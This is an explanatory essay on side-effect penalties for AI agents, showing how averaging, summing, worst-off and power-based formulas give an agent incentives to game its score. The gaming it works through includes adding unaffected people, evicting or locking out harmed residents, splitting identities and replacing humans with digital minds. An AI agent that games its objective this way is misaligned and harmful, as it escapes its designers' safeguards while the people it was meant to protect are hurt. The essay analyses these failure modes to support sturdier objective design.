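# Incentives to change who counts in population-sensitive side-effect penalties

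## What is a side-effect penalty, and how does the number of people enter it?

A side-effect penalty is an amount that a designer subtracts from an AI agent's score when its actions do harm outside its task. An AI agent is any system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a cleaning robot or a language model that operates a computer. In a standard example, a robot has to cross a room quickly and knocks over a vase on the shortest route. Its instructions don't mention the vase, so without a penalty, breaking it doesn't lower the robot's score.

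Some of these penalties measure harm to other people. The designer has to combine the harms to many people into a single number, usually by adding or averaging them, and the result depends on how many people there are and which of them are counted. An AI agent that learns to keep the number low can sometimes do so by changing either of these instead of reducing the harm. How serious this problem is depends heavily on the formula.

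### Rewards, values and baselines

Side-effect penalties come from reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a system learns by trial and error. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, or state. A policy is the rule an AI agent uses to pick its actions. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the aim as finding the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. A value function gives, for each state, the total reward someone can expect from then on by following a given policy, usually with later rewards discounted. Value functions can therefore stand in for welfare. If a student's value function drops from 10 to 2 after a robot has used her kitchen, she can expect to get much less out of that kitchen than before.

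Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the penalty a simple general form. At each step the AI agent receives

task reward − β × (deviation of the current state from a baseline state)

where β is a number that sets how heavily side effects weigh against the task. Their two illustrations are the vase and an omelette. Walking around the vase costs a few seconds, so a moderate β is enough to make the detour worthwhile. An omelette requires broken eggs, and there the large reward for finishing the dish outweighs the penalty. A strict ban on irreversible actions would forbid the omelette however much anyone wanted it, which is the main reason for preferring a penalty to a ban.

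The baseline is the reference point for measuring an AI agent's impact, often the scenario in which the agent takes no action (*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, 2026). Designers commonly choose one of three baselines, each of which has a known defect.

The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when somebody switched on the AI agent. But the world also changes by itself. Krakovna and colleagues built a small simulated sushi restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible and counts as a departure from the starting state, so a penalty with this baseline can lead the agent to take the dish off the belt.

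The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the AI agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten anyway, so the agent is no longer penalised for the dinner. But suppose the agent's task is to rescue a vase that is about to fall off the end of a belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline. The agent can collect its reward for the rescue and then put the vase back on the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting.

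Stepwise inaction compares the outcome with what would have followed if the AI agent had skipped only its latest action. Each effect is then penalized once, at the moment of the action, and the agent gains nothing by offsetting it later. This comparison can miss delayed harm, so the usual fix is to simulate both versions forward in time and compare those. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, show how this fix can fail. A robot has to open the front door to go to the store, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The robot is penalized for the future breakage when it opens the door, whether or not it then shuts it. One step later, the broken vase is already the default outcome, so the robot gains nothing by shutting the door. They recommend running the do-nothing comparison from the very beginning, but the choice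 is still open. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, chose the stepwise version because it avoids penalizing one action many times and gives no penalty for doing nothing.

A baseline defines what "worse" means for a given person, such as worse than at the start or worse than if the robot had stayed idle, but it doesn't determine which people to include.

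### The shared kitchen

The early penalties did not refer to people. The 2018 measure, relative reachability, is the average fall in the AI agent's own ability to reach each possible state of the world. The formula divides by the number of possible states, which the AI agent cannot change.

*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022) replaced the AI agent's own future abilities with other people's. Its motivating case is a kitchen that university students share and use after the AI agent has finished. The students follow fixed habits, and the AI agent can't pay them or give them orders, so it can affect them only through the state in which it leaves the kitchen. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) restates the idea with a robot chef that should clean up, leave some milk and keep allergens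 away from the next cook's food.

In one of the 2022 tests, preparing food leaves peanut traces in a kitchen, and the next cook is allergic to peanuts. When the AI agent's reward assumed that the agent itself would be the next user, the agent spent one step on ordinary cleaning, and the allergic cook then could not cook at all. The agent spent two steps disinfecting the kitchen when its reward included the cook's own value function, and the cook lost nothing.

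At every step, the AI agent receives its ordinary task reward multiplied by a number α₁. At the end, it also receives a term F, which summarises how the final state leaves everyone else, multiplied by α₂ and a discount factor. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues call α₁ and α₂ caring coefficients. With α₂ at zero, the AI agent is oblivious to others. In a simulated workshop with a single key, a small positive α₂ was enough for the AI agent to return the key on its way out, which barely reduced its own reward. With a much larger α₂, it hauled materials for the next worker and lost so much of its own reward that the average reward of the two fell.

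The number of people enters through F. The first definition, equation 2 in the paper, is the expected future return:

F = sum over V of P(V) × V(s′)

Here s′ is the state in which the AI agent leaves the kitchen, each V is one possible value function, and P(V) is its probability. Equation 4 changes one thing:

F = sum over V of P(V) × the lower of V(s′) and V(s₀)

where s₀ is the starting state. Taking the lower of the two values means that the AI agent loses reward for making things worse and gains none for making them better. That makes equation 4 a side-effect penalty in the proper sense, with the starting state as its baseline. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues left other baselines to future work. (Equation 3 keeps only the worst-off value function.)

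These rules were compared in a world where six agents each want to play with the same doll. The AI agent is one of the six and decides where to leave the doll, assigning equal probability to each agent's value function. Under Equation 2, it leaves the doll close to the majority. Under Equation 4, it leaves the doll where it was, because any move that suits the majority makes things worse for the sixth agent.

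If each value function in equation 2 belongs to a different person and all are equally likely, F is their average. With six people, each function has a weight of one sixth, because the probabilities sum to one. The paper does not describe F as an average over people, and says instead that the designer need not commit to how many agents there are. Each V could belong to a different agent, or the whole set could be guesses about what one agent values, "or anything in between". This helps a designer who knows little about the kitchen's users, but it also means that the formula gives the same answer in two different situations: four students, one of whom is sure to lose 8, and a single student who has a one-in-four chance of losing 8. What to do when the number of people is itself uncertain is a separate problem.

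The same averaging form appears in other papers. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (2025) defines "utilitarian social welfare" as a sum of expected utilities in which each type of person is weighted by its probability, so the result does not depend on the size of the population. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) discusses reward terms that rise with the average outcome of the other agents.

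Equation 5 works differently. It gives every person an index i and a separate caring coefficient αᵢ:

F = sum over i of αᵢ × (expected value of s′ for person i)

The probabilities inside the bracket in equation 5 still sum to one, but they now represent uncertainty about what one particular person values. The coefficients outside the bracket need not sum to any fixed total, so the equation is a weighted sum. A fifth student with a coefficient of 1 adds a new term and takes no weight from the other four, whereas in equation 2 the fifth student's weight has to come out of theirs.

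The coefficients can also exclude an agent. In another of the paper's experiments, agent 2 has a garden on the shortest path to an exit and loses 20 whenever anybody walks through it. When agent 2's coefficient is zero, the AI agent walks through the garden. At 1 it goes around, and at 10 it loses 50 by building a fence, which forces agent 3 to take a detour as well. The designers chose these coefficients, and the AI agent could not change them. The 2024 restatement lets an index stand for a subgroup as well as an individual. Even the plain sum then depends on how someone draws the groups, since a subgroup of thirty and a subgroup of one can each have a single coefficient.

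Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues admit two weaknesses. People's rewards may be on very different scales, which makes any sum or average of them hard to interpret. The AI agent may also have an incentive never to finish, because the term for other people arrives only when it does. They prove that this cannot happen with equation 2 if every step costs the agent something, there is no discounting, and finishing is possible. Outside those conditions the incentive can remain, and it is a small example of escaping a penalty without doing less harm.

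### Total, average and per-capita penalties

A stakeholder is anyone whose losses the penalty is meant to cover, whether a person, an animal or another AI system. A stakeholder's loss is how much worse off they are than in the baseline, or zero if they are no worse off. The counted set is the group of stakeholders that the penalty includes when it is calculated.

Suppose a house has four residents, A, B, C and D, each with a welfare of 10. A robot takes a shortcut that lowers A's welfare by 8, to 2, and leaves the others at 10.

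| Penalty | How to compute it | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Sum of losses over the counted set | 8 |
| Average | Sum of losses divided by the current size of the counted set | 8 ÷ 4 = 2 |
| Per-capita with a fixed denominator | Sum of losses divided by a reference number that the robot's actions do not change | 8 ÷ 4 = 2, if the reference number is 4 |

Suppose the shortcut is worth 3 to the robot and β is 1. Under the total penalty, the shortcut scores 5 less than the long way round, so the robot goes the long way. Under the average penalty, the shortcut scores 1 more, so the robot takes it. A designer can remove this difference by setting β to 4 for the average, because with a fixed four residents the total is always four times the average. But if the robot can affect how many residents the calculation includes, no single β can make the two penalties agree.

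The last two rows of the table give the same number for now and are easy to confuse. In *Be Considerate*, the designer supplies the set of value functions and their probabilities before training, and the AI agent's actions don't change either. With one value function per resident and equal weights, equation 4 always divides by four, so it is a fixed-denominator penalty. It would become an average penalty if the software redrew the list from whoever is present. A robot working among people who come and go would need some rule for updating its list, and redrawing it this way is the obvious choice.

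Average loss can differ from the fall in average welfare. In the house example, both happen to be 2, with average welfare falling from 10 to 8. If the shortcut also made B better off by 8, average welfare would return to 10, but the average loss would still be 2 because B's gain does not reduce A's loss. Equation 2 follows average welfare here, and equation 4 follows average loss. Tong and colleagues use both kinds of term in a single reward. One averages only the negative changes, and the other averages all changes, so gains can cancel losses. However, they average over randomly generated reward functions rather than people, and the designer fixes the number of functions.

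The two measures also give different results when the population changes. If a fifth person with a welfare of 5 moves into the original house, before any shortcut, average welfare drops from 10 to 9, though nobody is worse off. A penalty on falling average welfare would count against the robot if it let her in.

### Four ways to change the count

An AI agent might use four methods to lower a penalty without reducing the harm. Adding unaffected people to the counted set lowers an average (dilution). Removing a harmed person from the population keeps her loss out of the calculation. Excluding her drops her from the counted set but leaves her in the population. Splitting makes one party appear as several, through false identities or real copies.

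Published AI research includes side-effect penalties, baselines to measure them against, and methods for aggregating across people. It also shows that penalties can work on current systems. *RLVP* (2026) reports that a penalty cut an AI agent's destructive actions to a sixth of the level seen with training on outcomes alone, while the number of productive commands rose. That penalty applies to specific actions that software can check, and it does not depend on the number of people.

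Little AI research addresses the incentive to change the population itself. Growiec and Prettner (2025) come closest in *The Economics of p(doom)*, where they consider what an AI system powerful enough to control the size of the human population would do under different objectives. Maximising total welfare leads to as many people as possible with lives barely worth living. Maximising average welfare leads to a small population, by means that "could mean anything from birth control policies to outright killing". They infer this from the form of the objectives and do not simulate it. Their findings do not carry over directly to penalties, because they average welfare, and averaging losses can reward a larger population. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) design an objective that combines the power of many humans. They expect problems with population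 ethics and with who counts as human when such a system operates on a very large scale, but leave both questions open.

Most of the theory therefore has to come from other fields. Population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares outcomes containing different numbers of people, has the most to offer on adding and removing people. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) applies the field's impossibility results to AI objectives in general, though not to side-effect penalties in particular. Social choice theory, which studies rules for combining many people's interests into one ranking, bears on who is included and with what weight. Work on splitting comes from economics and computer science, which have long dealt with false identities. *Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity* (2025) proves that no measure of inequality can both resist false identities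 and satisfy the transfer principle, the standard requirement that moving money from a richer person to a poorer one should lower measured inequality. A penalty adds up losses and need not satisfy that principle, so the proof does not rule out a penalty that resists splitting.

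## How does adding unaffected people shrink an average penalty?

Let L be the total loss and n the number of stakeholders in the counted set. If k more people join, none of them worse off than in the baseline, L stays the same and the average penalty changes from

L ÷ n to L ÷ (n + k)

In the house where A has lost 8, adding twelve unaffected people cuts the average penalty from 8 ÷ 4 = 2 to 8 ÷ 16 = 0.5, but A's welfare is still 2.

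The first newcomer lowers the average penalty by 0.4 and the twelfth by only about 0.03. The penalty never reaches zero, but it only has to fall below what the AI agent gains by causing the harm. Suppose the designer has set β to 4 to match the total penalty. The penalty for the shortcut is then 8, more than the 3 the shortcut is worth to the robot, so the robot goes the long way. After seven people have moved in, the penalty is 4 × 8 ÷ 11, or about 2.9, and the robot takes the shortcut.

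Adding people who are harmed also lowers the average, as long as each one loses less than the current average. If a fifth resident moves in and loses 1, the penalty falls to 9 ÷ 5 = 1.8, even though the robot has now harmed two people instead of one.

When the AI agent has to bring people in depends on when the software counts them. If the penalty comes only at the end of the task, as in the design by Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, and the software counts whoever is there then, the agent can do the damage first and bring people in afterwards. If there is a penalty at every step, the newcomers have to be there before the damage. In both cases, bringing them in adds no penalty of its own, because it makes nobody worse off.

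### How newcomers can mask a loss

The closest published treatment of dilution is about poverty statistics. The poverty gap index adds up how far each poor person falls short of the poverty line, as a fraction of the line, and divides by the whole population. Hassoun (2010), in *Another Mere Addition Paradox?*, considers six people and a poverty line of 4. Two of them have 1 unit each and the rest have at least 4, so the index is (0.75 + 0.75) ÷ 6 = 0.25. Then a third person falls into poverty, with 3 units, and two people above the line join the population. The index is now 1.75 ÷ 8, or about 0.22. Measured poverty has fallen, although one more person is poor and nobody has escaped poverty. Hassoun finds the same reversal in a more complex index that also accounts for inequality.

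Hassoun argues that merely adding a person who is not poor should never reduce measured poverty. The simplest fix is to stop dividing by the population. Hassoun also points out that anyone who acted on the original indexes would have a reason to spend money attracting rich people instead of helping poor ones. This is a limited problem for a statistic, because officials can read it as a description and use their own judgement about what to do, but an AI agent trained on a penalty acts on the number itself.

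A penalty on average loss does not depend on how well off the newcomers are, as long as they lose nothing. If the penalty is instead the fall in average welfare, their welfare also affects it. The table shows what happens when people with a welfare of 12 move in after the robot has harmed A. Average welfare was 10 before the harm.

| Newcomers | Average loss | Average welfare | Fall in average welfare |
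|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 8.8 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 12 | 0.5 | 11 | none (a rise of 1) |

Four such newcomers are enough to cancel the harm in the score, and twelve make it look like an improvement. One newcomer with a welfare of 18 would also cancel it. In general, the harm disappears from the score when the newcomers' welfare exceeds the old average by a combined total of at least L. A familiar objection to average utilitarianism, the ethical theory that ranks outcomes by average welfare, uses the same arithmetic.

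This version also gives the AI agent a reason to let in well-off people and keep out badly off people, because letting in anyone whose welfare is below the average counts against the agent. Under average loss, the agent has no reason to prefer one unaffected newcomer to another.

### When adding people pays

Finding and housing people usually costs something. Let c be the cost to the AI agent of each added stakeholder, w the penalty weight (β in the earlier formulas) and n₀ the original size of the counted set. If the AI agent does the harm and enlarges the set to n, using average loss, it pays

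w × L ÷ n + c × (n − n₀)

The first term shrinks as n grows and the second rises. Their sum is smallest where one more person saves exactly what that person costs, at w × L ÷ n² = c. The best size is therefore

n = √(w × L ÷ c)

as long as this is larger than n₀. With w = 10, L = 8 and c = 0.2, the best size is √400 = 20, so the AI agent enlarges the set from 4 to 20. The sixteen newcomers cost it 3.2 and reduce the weighted penalty from 20 to 4. It pays 7.2 in all for a harm that would otherwise have cost it 20.

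Dilution lowers the penalty for harm, so harmful actions worth between 7.2 and 20 to the robot become attractive. If the shortcut is worth only 3, the robot still does better by going the long way.

Adding people reduces the AI agent's total by a larger proportion when the harm is greater. Once the agent is adding people, the lowest total it can incur is 2√(w × L × c) − c × n₀, which grows roughly with the square root of the loss. If A and others lost 32 in total instead of 8, the undiluted penalty would quadruple to 80, but the agent would enlarge the set to 40 and incur only 15.2. If a designer responds by quadrupling w to 40, the lowest total for the original harm only about doubles, and the agent has a reason to bring in twice as many people.

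Whether the AI agent adds people depends on c, the amount it gives up for each one. The first newcomer lowers the average penalty by 80 ÷ 4 − 80 ÷ 5 = 4, so the agent adds nobody if c is greater than 4. A household robot can't easily find sixteen lodgers, but a software agent whose counted set is a list of registered users may be able to invite thousands of people with almost no effort, and creating false identities could take even less.

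### Dilution that nobody intends

An average penalty is also smaller where more people are already present, even if the AI agent does nothing to change the population. The same harm to A gives a penalty of 2 in a house of four and 0.000008 in a city of a million. A robot that was careful in a small household can therefore become careless in a large building with the same software and the same β.

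Designers can cause dilution too, sometimes with good intentions. Suppose a designer adds 36 neighbours to the four people the robot already counts. This protects the neighbours from harms the robot previously ignored, but it also reduces the penalty for harming A from 8 ÷ 4 = 2 to 8 ÷ 40 = 0.2. With a total penalty, adding people to the counted set can never weaken the protection of someone already in it.

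Some cases fall between deliberately adding people and benefiting from them by pure accident. Suppose the software counts whoever is in the house, and the residents sometimes give parties. During training, shortcuts on party nights bring smaller penalties, so trial and error can teach the robot to save its shortcuts for those nights. The robot can learn this without inviting anyone or representing the denominator. Forbidding it to bring in guests wouldn't help, because it is only choosing when to do harm.

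### Does comparability justify the average?

The best argument for dividing by the number of people is that it makes penalties comparable between places of different sizes. Suppose the designer tunes β in the house and then moves the robot to an apartment block with forty residents, where ten people lose 8 each because of its habits. The total penalty is ten times as large as in the house, and if the robot's work is not worth ten times as much, it may stop working altogether. The average penalty is 2 in both places. Economists call this property replication invariance, which means that copying a population several times should leave the measure unchanged. The handbook *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* gives the same reason for using replication-invariant measures.

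Replication invariance is hard to combine with a ban on dilution. Hassoun and Subramanian (2012) proved in *An aspect of variable population poverty comparisons* that replication invariance conflicts with other plausible requirements for measuring poverty. Subramanian (2012) traces the conflict in *Variable Populations and the Measurement of Poverty and Inequality* to a requirement called population focus, under which adding someone who is not poor leaves poverty unchanged.

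The house has one resident who has lost 8 and three who are unaffected. Copying the whole house gives two harmed residents and six unaffected ones, and by replication invariance the penalty stays the same. Removing three of the unaffected residents also leaves the penalty unchanged, by population focus. The result is the original house plus a second resident who has lost 8. Any rule that meets both requirements therefore lets the robot harm a second person without increasing the penalty.

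Defenders of averages can also appeal to probability. On one view that Hassoun discusses, a population is poorer if a person you meet in it is more likely to be poor. Likewise, someone about to become a random resident of the house would rather have a 1 in 16 chance of being A than a 1 in 4 chance. Hassoun accepts that such a person might reasonably prefer to enter a society with a smaller proportion of poor people, but denies that this makes the amount of poverty smaller. The same reply applies to penalties, because the robot has done A the same harm in either house, even if a prospective resident has reason to choose the one with the lower chance of being A.

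A fixed denominator keeps most of the benefit. If the designer sets the reference number to 4 in the house and 40 in the block, the penalty is 2 in both. If twelve people then move into the house, the penalty for harming A is still 8 ÷ 4 = 2. This avoids the contradiction because the penalty depends on the reference number as well as on who is present. The designer changes that number when moving the robot to a larger building, but the robot can't change it by inviting guests.

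Dividing by a constant is the same as using a total penalty with a smaller β. The designer can therefore make penalties comparable across settings by choosing a weight for each one, so comparability is no reason to divide by the current number of people. A live count is easier to justify where populations change a lot for ordinary reasons. If the block grows from 40 residents to 400 and the reference number stays at 40, the same rate of harm per resident produces ten times the penalty. The designer then has to update the number from a source that the AI agent can't influence, such as a municipal register.

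Even with a fixed denominator, harming one person scores very little where the reference number is large. A robot that serves both buildings would therefore have a reason to do its damaging jobs in the block, where a loss of 8 scores 0.2 instead of 2.

### Attainable utility preservation

Attainable utility preservation is a side-effect penalty that uses the same kind of average, over goals instead of people. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) observe that damage tends to hinder many goals at once. Spilled paint in a factory, for example, interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor. The designer gives the AI agent a finite list of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random, and penalizes actions that change how well the agent could pursue them.

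Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, write the penalty as

(λ ÷ number of functions) × sum over i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could expect from function i if it took action a in state s and then acted as well as possible for that function. λ has the same role as β. The vertical bars mean that gains count as well as losses.

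Adding unaffected functions shrinks an average penalty just as adding unaffected people does. If an action shifts only one of four functions, by 8, the average change is 2. With twelve more functions that the action does not affect, it is 0.5. But the AI agent can't add functions, because the designer supplies the list. In the 2020 experiments, the network that estimated the Q-values also stayed frozen while the agent trained on the penalty. If the software updates a list of people to match whoever is present, the agent could lengthen it by bringing in more people.

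The designer can still dilute this penalty by accident, by adding auxiliary functions that the damage doesn't affect. In SafeLife, a game built on patterns of living and dead cells, Turner and colleagues got good results with a single auxiliary function. On one task, the agent earned 111% of the reward of an agent trained without the penalty and caused 39% of the side effects. Lists of four or eight functions did badly, although longer lists had helped in earlier, much smaller environments. Dilution could explain this, but the experiments did not test that explanation, and poorly learned Q-values are another possible cause.

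The 2019 version has a different denominator. It divides the summed changes by the total that the agent could attain across all the functions by doing nothing in its current state. The purpose is again comparability, and here it worked: with random functions and several different environments, λ = 1 was always the point above which the agent refused to finish its task. (Finishing reduced every auxiliary value to zero, so the penalty was exactly λ, against a reward of 1.)

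However, this denominator depends on the state, which the agent's actions change. Suppose λ is 1 and the agent moves from a state where the total is 10 to one where it is 20. The penalty for the move is about 10 ÷ 10 = 1. Afterwards, the penalty for an action that changes the auxiliary values by 8 is 0.4 instead of 0.8, so after three such actions the agent has avoided more penalty than the move added. Counting gains as well as losses makes the penalty for this kind of dilution high, but doesn't rule it out. Turner and colleagues tested whether the agent would artificially lower its measured penalty, but their test was the rescued vase that the agent puts back on the belt, which doesn't involve changing the denominator.

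Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, get rid of the denominator altogether. They replace the auxiliary functions with a fixed set of overseers, such as smaller AI models that score each proposed action, and add up how far the scores differ from those of a cautious default action. An overseer that sees no difference adds zero to the sum and dilutes nothing. In place of a scale term, they adjust λ during use:

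new λ = old λ + η × (observed loss − target loss)

where η sets the size of the adjustment. With η = 0.1 and a target of 0.05, a violation with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.095, and each safe action lowers it by 0.005, so it takes nineteen safe actions to undo the effect of one violation. In tests on coding tasks and text-based games, violation rates came out close to the chosen targets.

Adjusting λ based on the observed loss is another way to get comparable penalties without dividing by a headcount. It would also correct for some dilution, because λ rises if a smaller penalty leads to more violations. But the correction depends on how the designer defines the loss. If the loss were the share of people harmed, adding unaffected people would lower it, and λ would fall even though the number of people harmed stayed the same.

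## What do sums, minimums and power-based rules reward instead?

Dilution can't affect a rule that never divides by the number of people, but its result can still change when somebody joins or leaves the counted set. The table shows what happens in the house after the shortcut has caused A a loss of 8. We assume that the software counts whoever is present and ignores any harm people suffer by leaving.

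| Change in the counted set | Average loss | Sum of losses | Fall in total welfare | Fall in lowest welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody joins or leaves | 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| An unaffected person with a welfare of 10 joins | 1.6 | 8 | none (a rise of 2) | 8 |
| B, who is unaffected, leaves | 2.67 | 8 | 18 | 8 |
| A leaves | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

A's departure makes total welfare worse, because the total also loses A's remaining 2. Under the other three rules, it removes the whole penalty.

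### Sums of losses

Suppose the robot varnishes the floor, and the fumes harm each person in the house by 2 units. With four people at home, the total penalty is 8. If the robot waits until two of them have gone to work, both the penalty and the harm fall to 4, which is what the designer wanted. But the penalty is also 4 if the robot locks those two out on a winter night and the software counts only the people indoors. If locking them out is quicker than waiting, the robot has a reason to do it.

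A sum of losses can also give the robot a reason to keep newcomers away. Suppose its noisy routine causes each resident a loss of 1 a month, compared with a robot that stands idle. A new lodger then adds 12 a year to the total penalty, even if she is glad to have the room, because the penalty ignores her gains. She wouldn't change an average penalty, since she loses as much as everyone else. A per-capita penalty with a fixed denominator has the same problem as the sum.

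Negative utilitarianism, the theory that people should only minimise suffering, faces a similar objection. As Knutsson (2019) explains in *The world destruction argument*, critics say the theory implies that anyone who could painlessly kill everyone should do so, because nobody would be left to suffer. In one version of the objection, this holds even in a paradise where only a little mild suffering remains. A total penalty has the same implication if dead people drop out of the counted set, but not if death counts as a large enough loss.

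### Sums of welfare

If the penalty is the fall in total welfare, new people can make up for harm to existing ones. Four lodgers with a welfare of 2 each, no better off than A is now, raise the total in the house from 32 back to 40, so the penalty disappears. Under average welfare, the same lodgers would have increased the penalty.

Total welfare discourages the robot from removing anyone whose welfare is above zero. Evicting B lowers the total by 10. But if evicting B makes room for someone with a welfare of 12, the total rises by 2, so the robot has a reason to make the swap.

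### The replacement argument

Total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by their total welfare, has the same implication on a larger scale. Knutsson quotes the philosopher Dale Jamieson's 1984 statement of the "replacement argument", which says that a total utilitarian can't object to painlessly killing everyone alive if equally happy people, who would not otherwise have lived, take their place. In Knutsson's own version, the replacements could be genetically modified animals, brains in vats or sentient machines, and total welfare need only be slightly higher than before.

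Digital minds, which run on computers, make the argument more pressing because they might need far fewer resources than humans. Suppose the house has 40 units of resources and each of its four residents needs 10 units to reach a welfare of 10, while a digital mind needs only 1 unit to reach the same welfare. Replacing one resident with ten digital minds raises total welfare from 40 to 130, and replacing all four residents this way raises it to 400. The total view counts each replacement as an improvement, so it gives no reason to stop before every human has been replaced.

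*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) discusses mass-produced digital minds that could have much stronger claims to resources than any human. *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a polemical guest commentary in AI Frontiers, describes Shulman and Bostrom's proposed compromise, which gives such minds 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%. The commentary objects that utilitarians who had to choose between the two groups would still choose the AIs. Total welfare alone can't justify even the 0.01%, since in the example above a unit of resources produces a welfare of 1 when a human uses it and 10 when a digital mind does.

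Some utilitarians accept the conclusion, or something close to it. Knutsson cites Torbjörn Tännsjö, who thinks humans should step aside for wiser and happier beings. As far as Knutsson knows, Tännsjö has not defended killing anyone to bring this about. Accepting the conclusion can't help the designer of a side-effect penalty, because the penalty is meant to protect the people who are already there.

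Another reply is that killing everyone would almost never be the best option in practice. Knutsson finds it plausible that total utilitarians would do best to develop advanced AI carefully and peacefully, but he adds that someone might one day be confident enough in an AI system's values that replacing people would be the better option by utilitarian standards. A penalty designer who relies on this reply is hoping that replacing people never becomes the better option.

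Utilitarians can also say that people get better results by following firm rules against killing than by calculating each case. Knutsson answers that under their theory the killing would still be right whenever it produced the most welfare. The utilitarian reply is weaker still for an AI agent trained directly on total welfare, unless the designer separately adds a rule against killing.

The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer tried to block the replacement of persons by changing what counts as a benefit. McMahan (2025) examines his argument in *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?* Singer holds that creating an animal with an equally good life can make up for painlessly killing one that isn't aware of itself. He denies this for persons, who can want to go on living. The legal philosopher Herbert Hart asked why satisfying new people's desires couldn't make up for the desire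 frustrated by a killing. Singer replied that a new desire is like a debt, and satisfying it only pays the debt off. People don't make themselves thirsty just because there is plenty of water. On this view, creating people and satisfying their desires can't make up for killing someone.

A penalty on losses has the same structure. A newcomer who loses nothing adds zero, so she can't make up for A's loss of 8.

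McMahan rejects the debt view. If satisfying a desire only brought someone back to neutral, no life could be worth living, and having children would be wrong. Singer avoids this result by giving happiness a value independent of desires. But McMahan argues that if this value can justify creating a person who will have many frustrated desires, enough of it can also outweigh one person's desire to stay alive. He agrees that persons are not replaceable, but defends the claim on other grounds. His objection is less of a problem for a penalty, which only has to discourage harm and doesn't have to explain why lives are worth living. In practice, the problem arises when the robot turns lodgers away because its noise would bother them.

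AI Frontiers proposes weighting each being's welfare by how closely it is connected to whoever makes the choice. In a penalty, these weights would work like the caring coefficients in *Be Considerate*. If each digital mind has a weight of 0.01, the ten that replace one resident add only 1 to the total, while losing the resident subtracts 10. But if a thousand digital minds could live on one resident's share, they would add 100. Any fixed weight above zero only raises the number of newcomers needed for replacement to increase the total.

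### Worst-off rules

A worst-off rule, such as Equation 3 in *Be Considerate*, depends only on the welfare of the person who has the least. After the harm to A, the lowest welfare in the house is 2. Newcomers with welfare above 2 don't change that minimum, however many there are, so the robot can't use them to hide the harm.

The robot can still raise the score by getting A out of the counted set, which brings the lowest welfare back to 10. It also has a reason to keep out anyone worse off than the current residents, even if moving in would help them a lot.

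This rule can miss harm to others when someone is already badly off. If a fifth resident had a welfare of 1 from the start, the robot could reduce the other four from 10 to 1 without any penalty. A rule based on the largest loss instead of the lowest welfare avoids this problem but has a similar one. Once A has lost 8, the robot can take up to 8 from each of the others without increasing the penalty.

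### Measuring power in bits

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose that an AI agent should look after people's power, meaning their ability to attain a wide range of possible goals, instead of their welfare. The agent doesn't have to know what anyone wants, but it does need a model of how people act when they have a given goal. In 2026, Heitzig and Potham derived a revised measure, largely from axioms. The measure is an objective for the agent to maximise, and they also suggest using it to limit what an agent with another task may do.

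For each goal a person might have, the agent estimates C, the probability that the person will attain it, with a discount for delay. The person's power is

I = log₂ (sum over goals of C^ζ)

If someone can be sure of attaining whichever of four goals they choose, their power is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Each further bit doubles the number of goals. Because the exponent ζ is greater than 1, reliable options count for more. With ζ = 2, a choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit, while a choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, is worth 0 bits. In the 2026 version, power can't fall below 0 bits, because the current state of the world always satisfies at least one possible goal. In the 2025 version, it can be negative when a person has very little control.

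The power of everyone together is

P = −log₂ (sum over people of 2^(−ξI))

Less powerful people contribute larger terms to the sum, and a larger sum means a lower P. The number ξ sets how strongly the measure favours the least powerful. Heitzig and Potham (2025) chose ξ = 1. If four people each have 2 bits of power, each term is ¼, the sum is 1 and P is 0.

| Situation | Sum | P |
|---|---|---|
| Four people with 2 bits each | 1 | 0 |
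| One of them drops out of the set | 0.75 | 0.415 |
| One of them falls to 0 bits but stays in the set | 1.75 | −0.807 |
| A fifth person with 2 bits joins | 1.25 | −0.322 |
| A fifth person with 10 bits joins | 1.001 | −0.001 |

P rises if the agent removes someone from the set, but falls if that person stays in the set and loses all choice. It also falls when anyone joins, even someone far more powerful than the rest.

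This follows from two of the axioms. Under one, adding a person with infinite power doesn't change P. Heitzig and Potham adopt it because their main concern is people who lack power, so they want the most powerful to carry very little weight. Under the other, P rises whenever any one person's power rises. Adding a person with finite power must therefore lower P, since P would stay the same if that person's power were infinite.

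The same axiom means that dropping a person from the set raises P exactly as much as making her all-powerful would, so the agent could not score better by helping her. Dropping one of the four people raises P as much as giving all four a choice of about 5.3 goals instead of four. When everyone has equal power and ξ is 1, halving the number of people raises P as much as doubling the number of goals each person can attain.

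P works much like a sum of losses, except that anything short of unlimited power counts as a loss. Every real person therefore adds to the sum, even someone unaffected, who would add nothing to an ordinary sum of losses. If nobody is in the set, the sum is zero, P is infinite, and the agent's reward in the 2025 version, which is always negative while people are present, reaches its maximum of zero. Negative utilitarianism faces the same objection, that having no people gives the best possible score.

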